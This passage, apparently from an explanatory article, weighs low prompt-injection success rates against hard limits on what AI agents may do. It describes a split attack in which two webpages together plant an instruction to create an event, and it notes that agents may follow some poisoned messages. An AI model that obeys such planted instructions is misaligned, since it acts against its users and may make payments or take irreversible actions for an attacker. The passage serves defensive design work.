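People who favour limits on the agent's powers reply that a low failure rate isn't a security guarantee. Simon Willison has argued that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers keep trying until they find one that works. Even at CoER's 0.2%, an agent that read 10,000 poisoned messages would follow about 20 of them. The rate also applies only to the attacks in the test. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish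 that a model is reliable in other settings.

Limits on what an agent can do can also stop attacks split into parts that each look harmless. An attacker might use one webpage for an instruction to create an event and another for the event's name, "marmalade". Chang and colleagues note that a defence that inspects each page separately may miss such an attack. Barring the agent from creating events while browsing would stop it whatever the pages contained.

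The two approaches can be combined, and Google uses both. The argument for limits is strongest when an agent can do something expensive or irreversible. An agent that makes payments can have a maximum amount and a fixed list of recipients, which still apply if the model follows a planted instruction. An agent that only writes summaries has few actions to restrict, so keeping a planted falsehood from the user depends mostly on the model.
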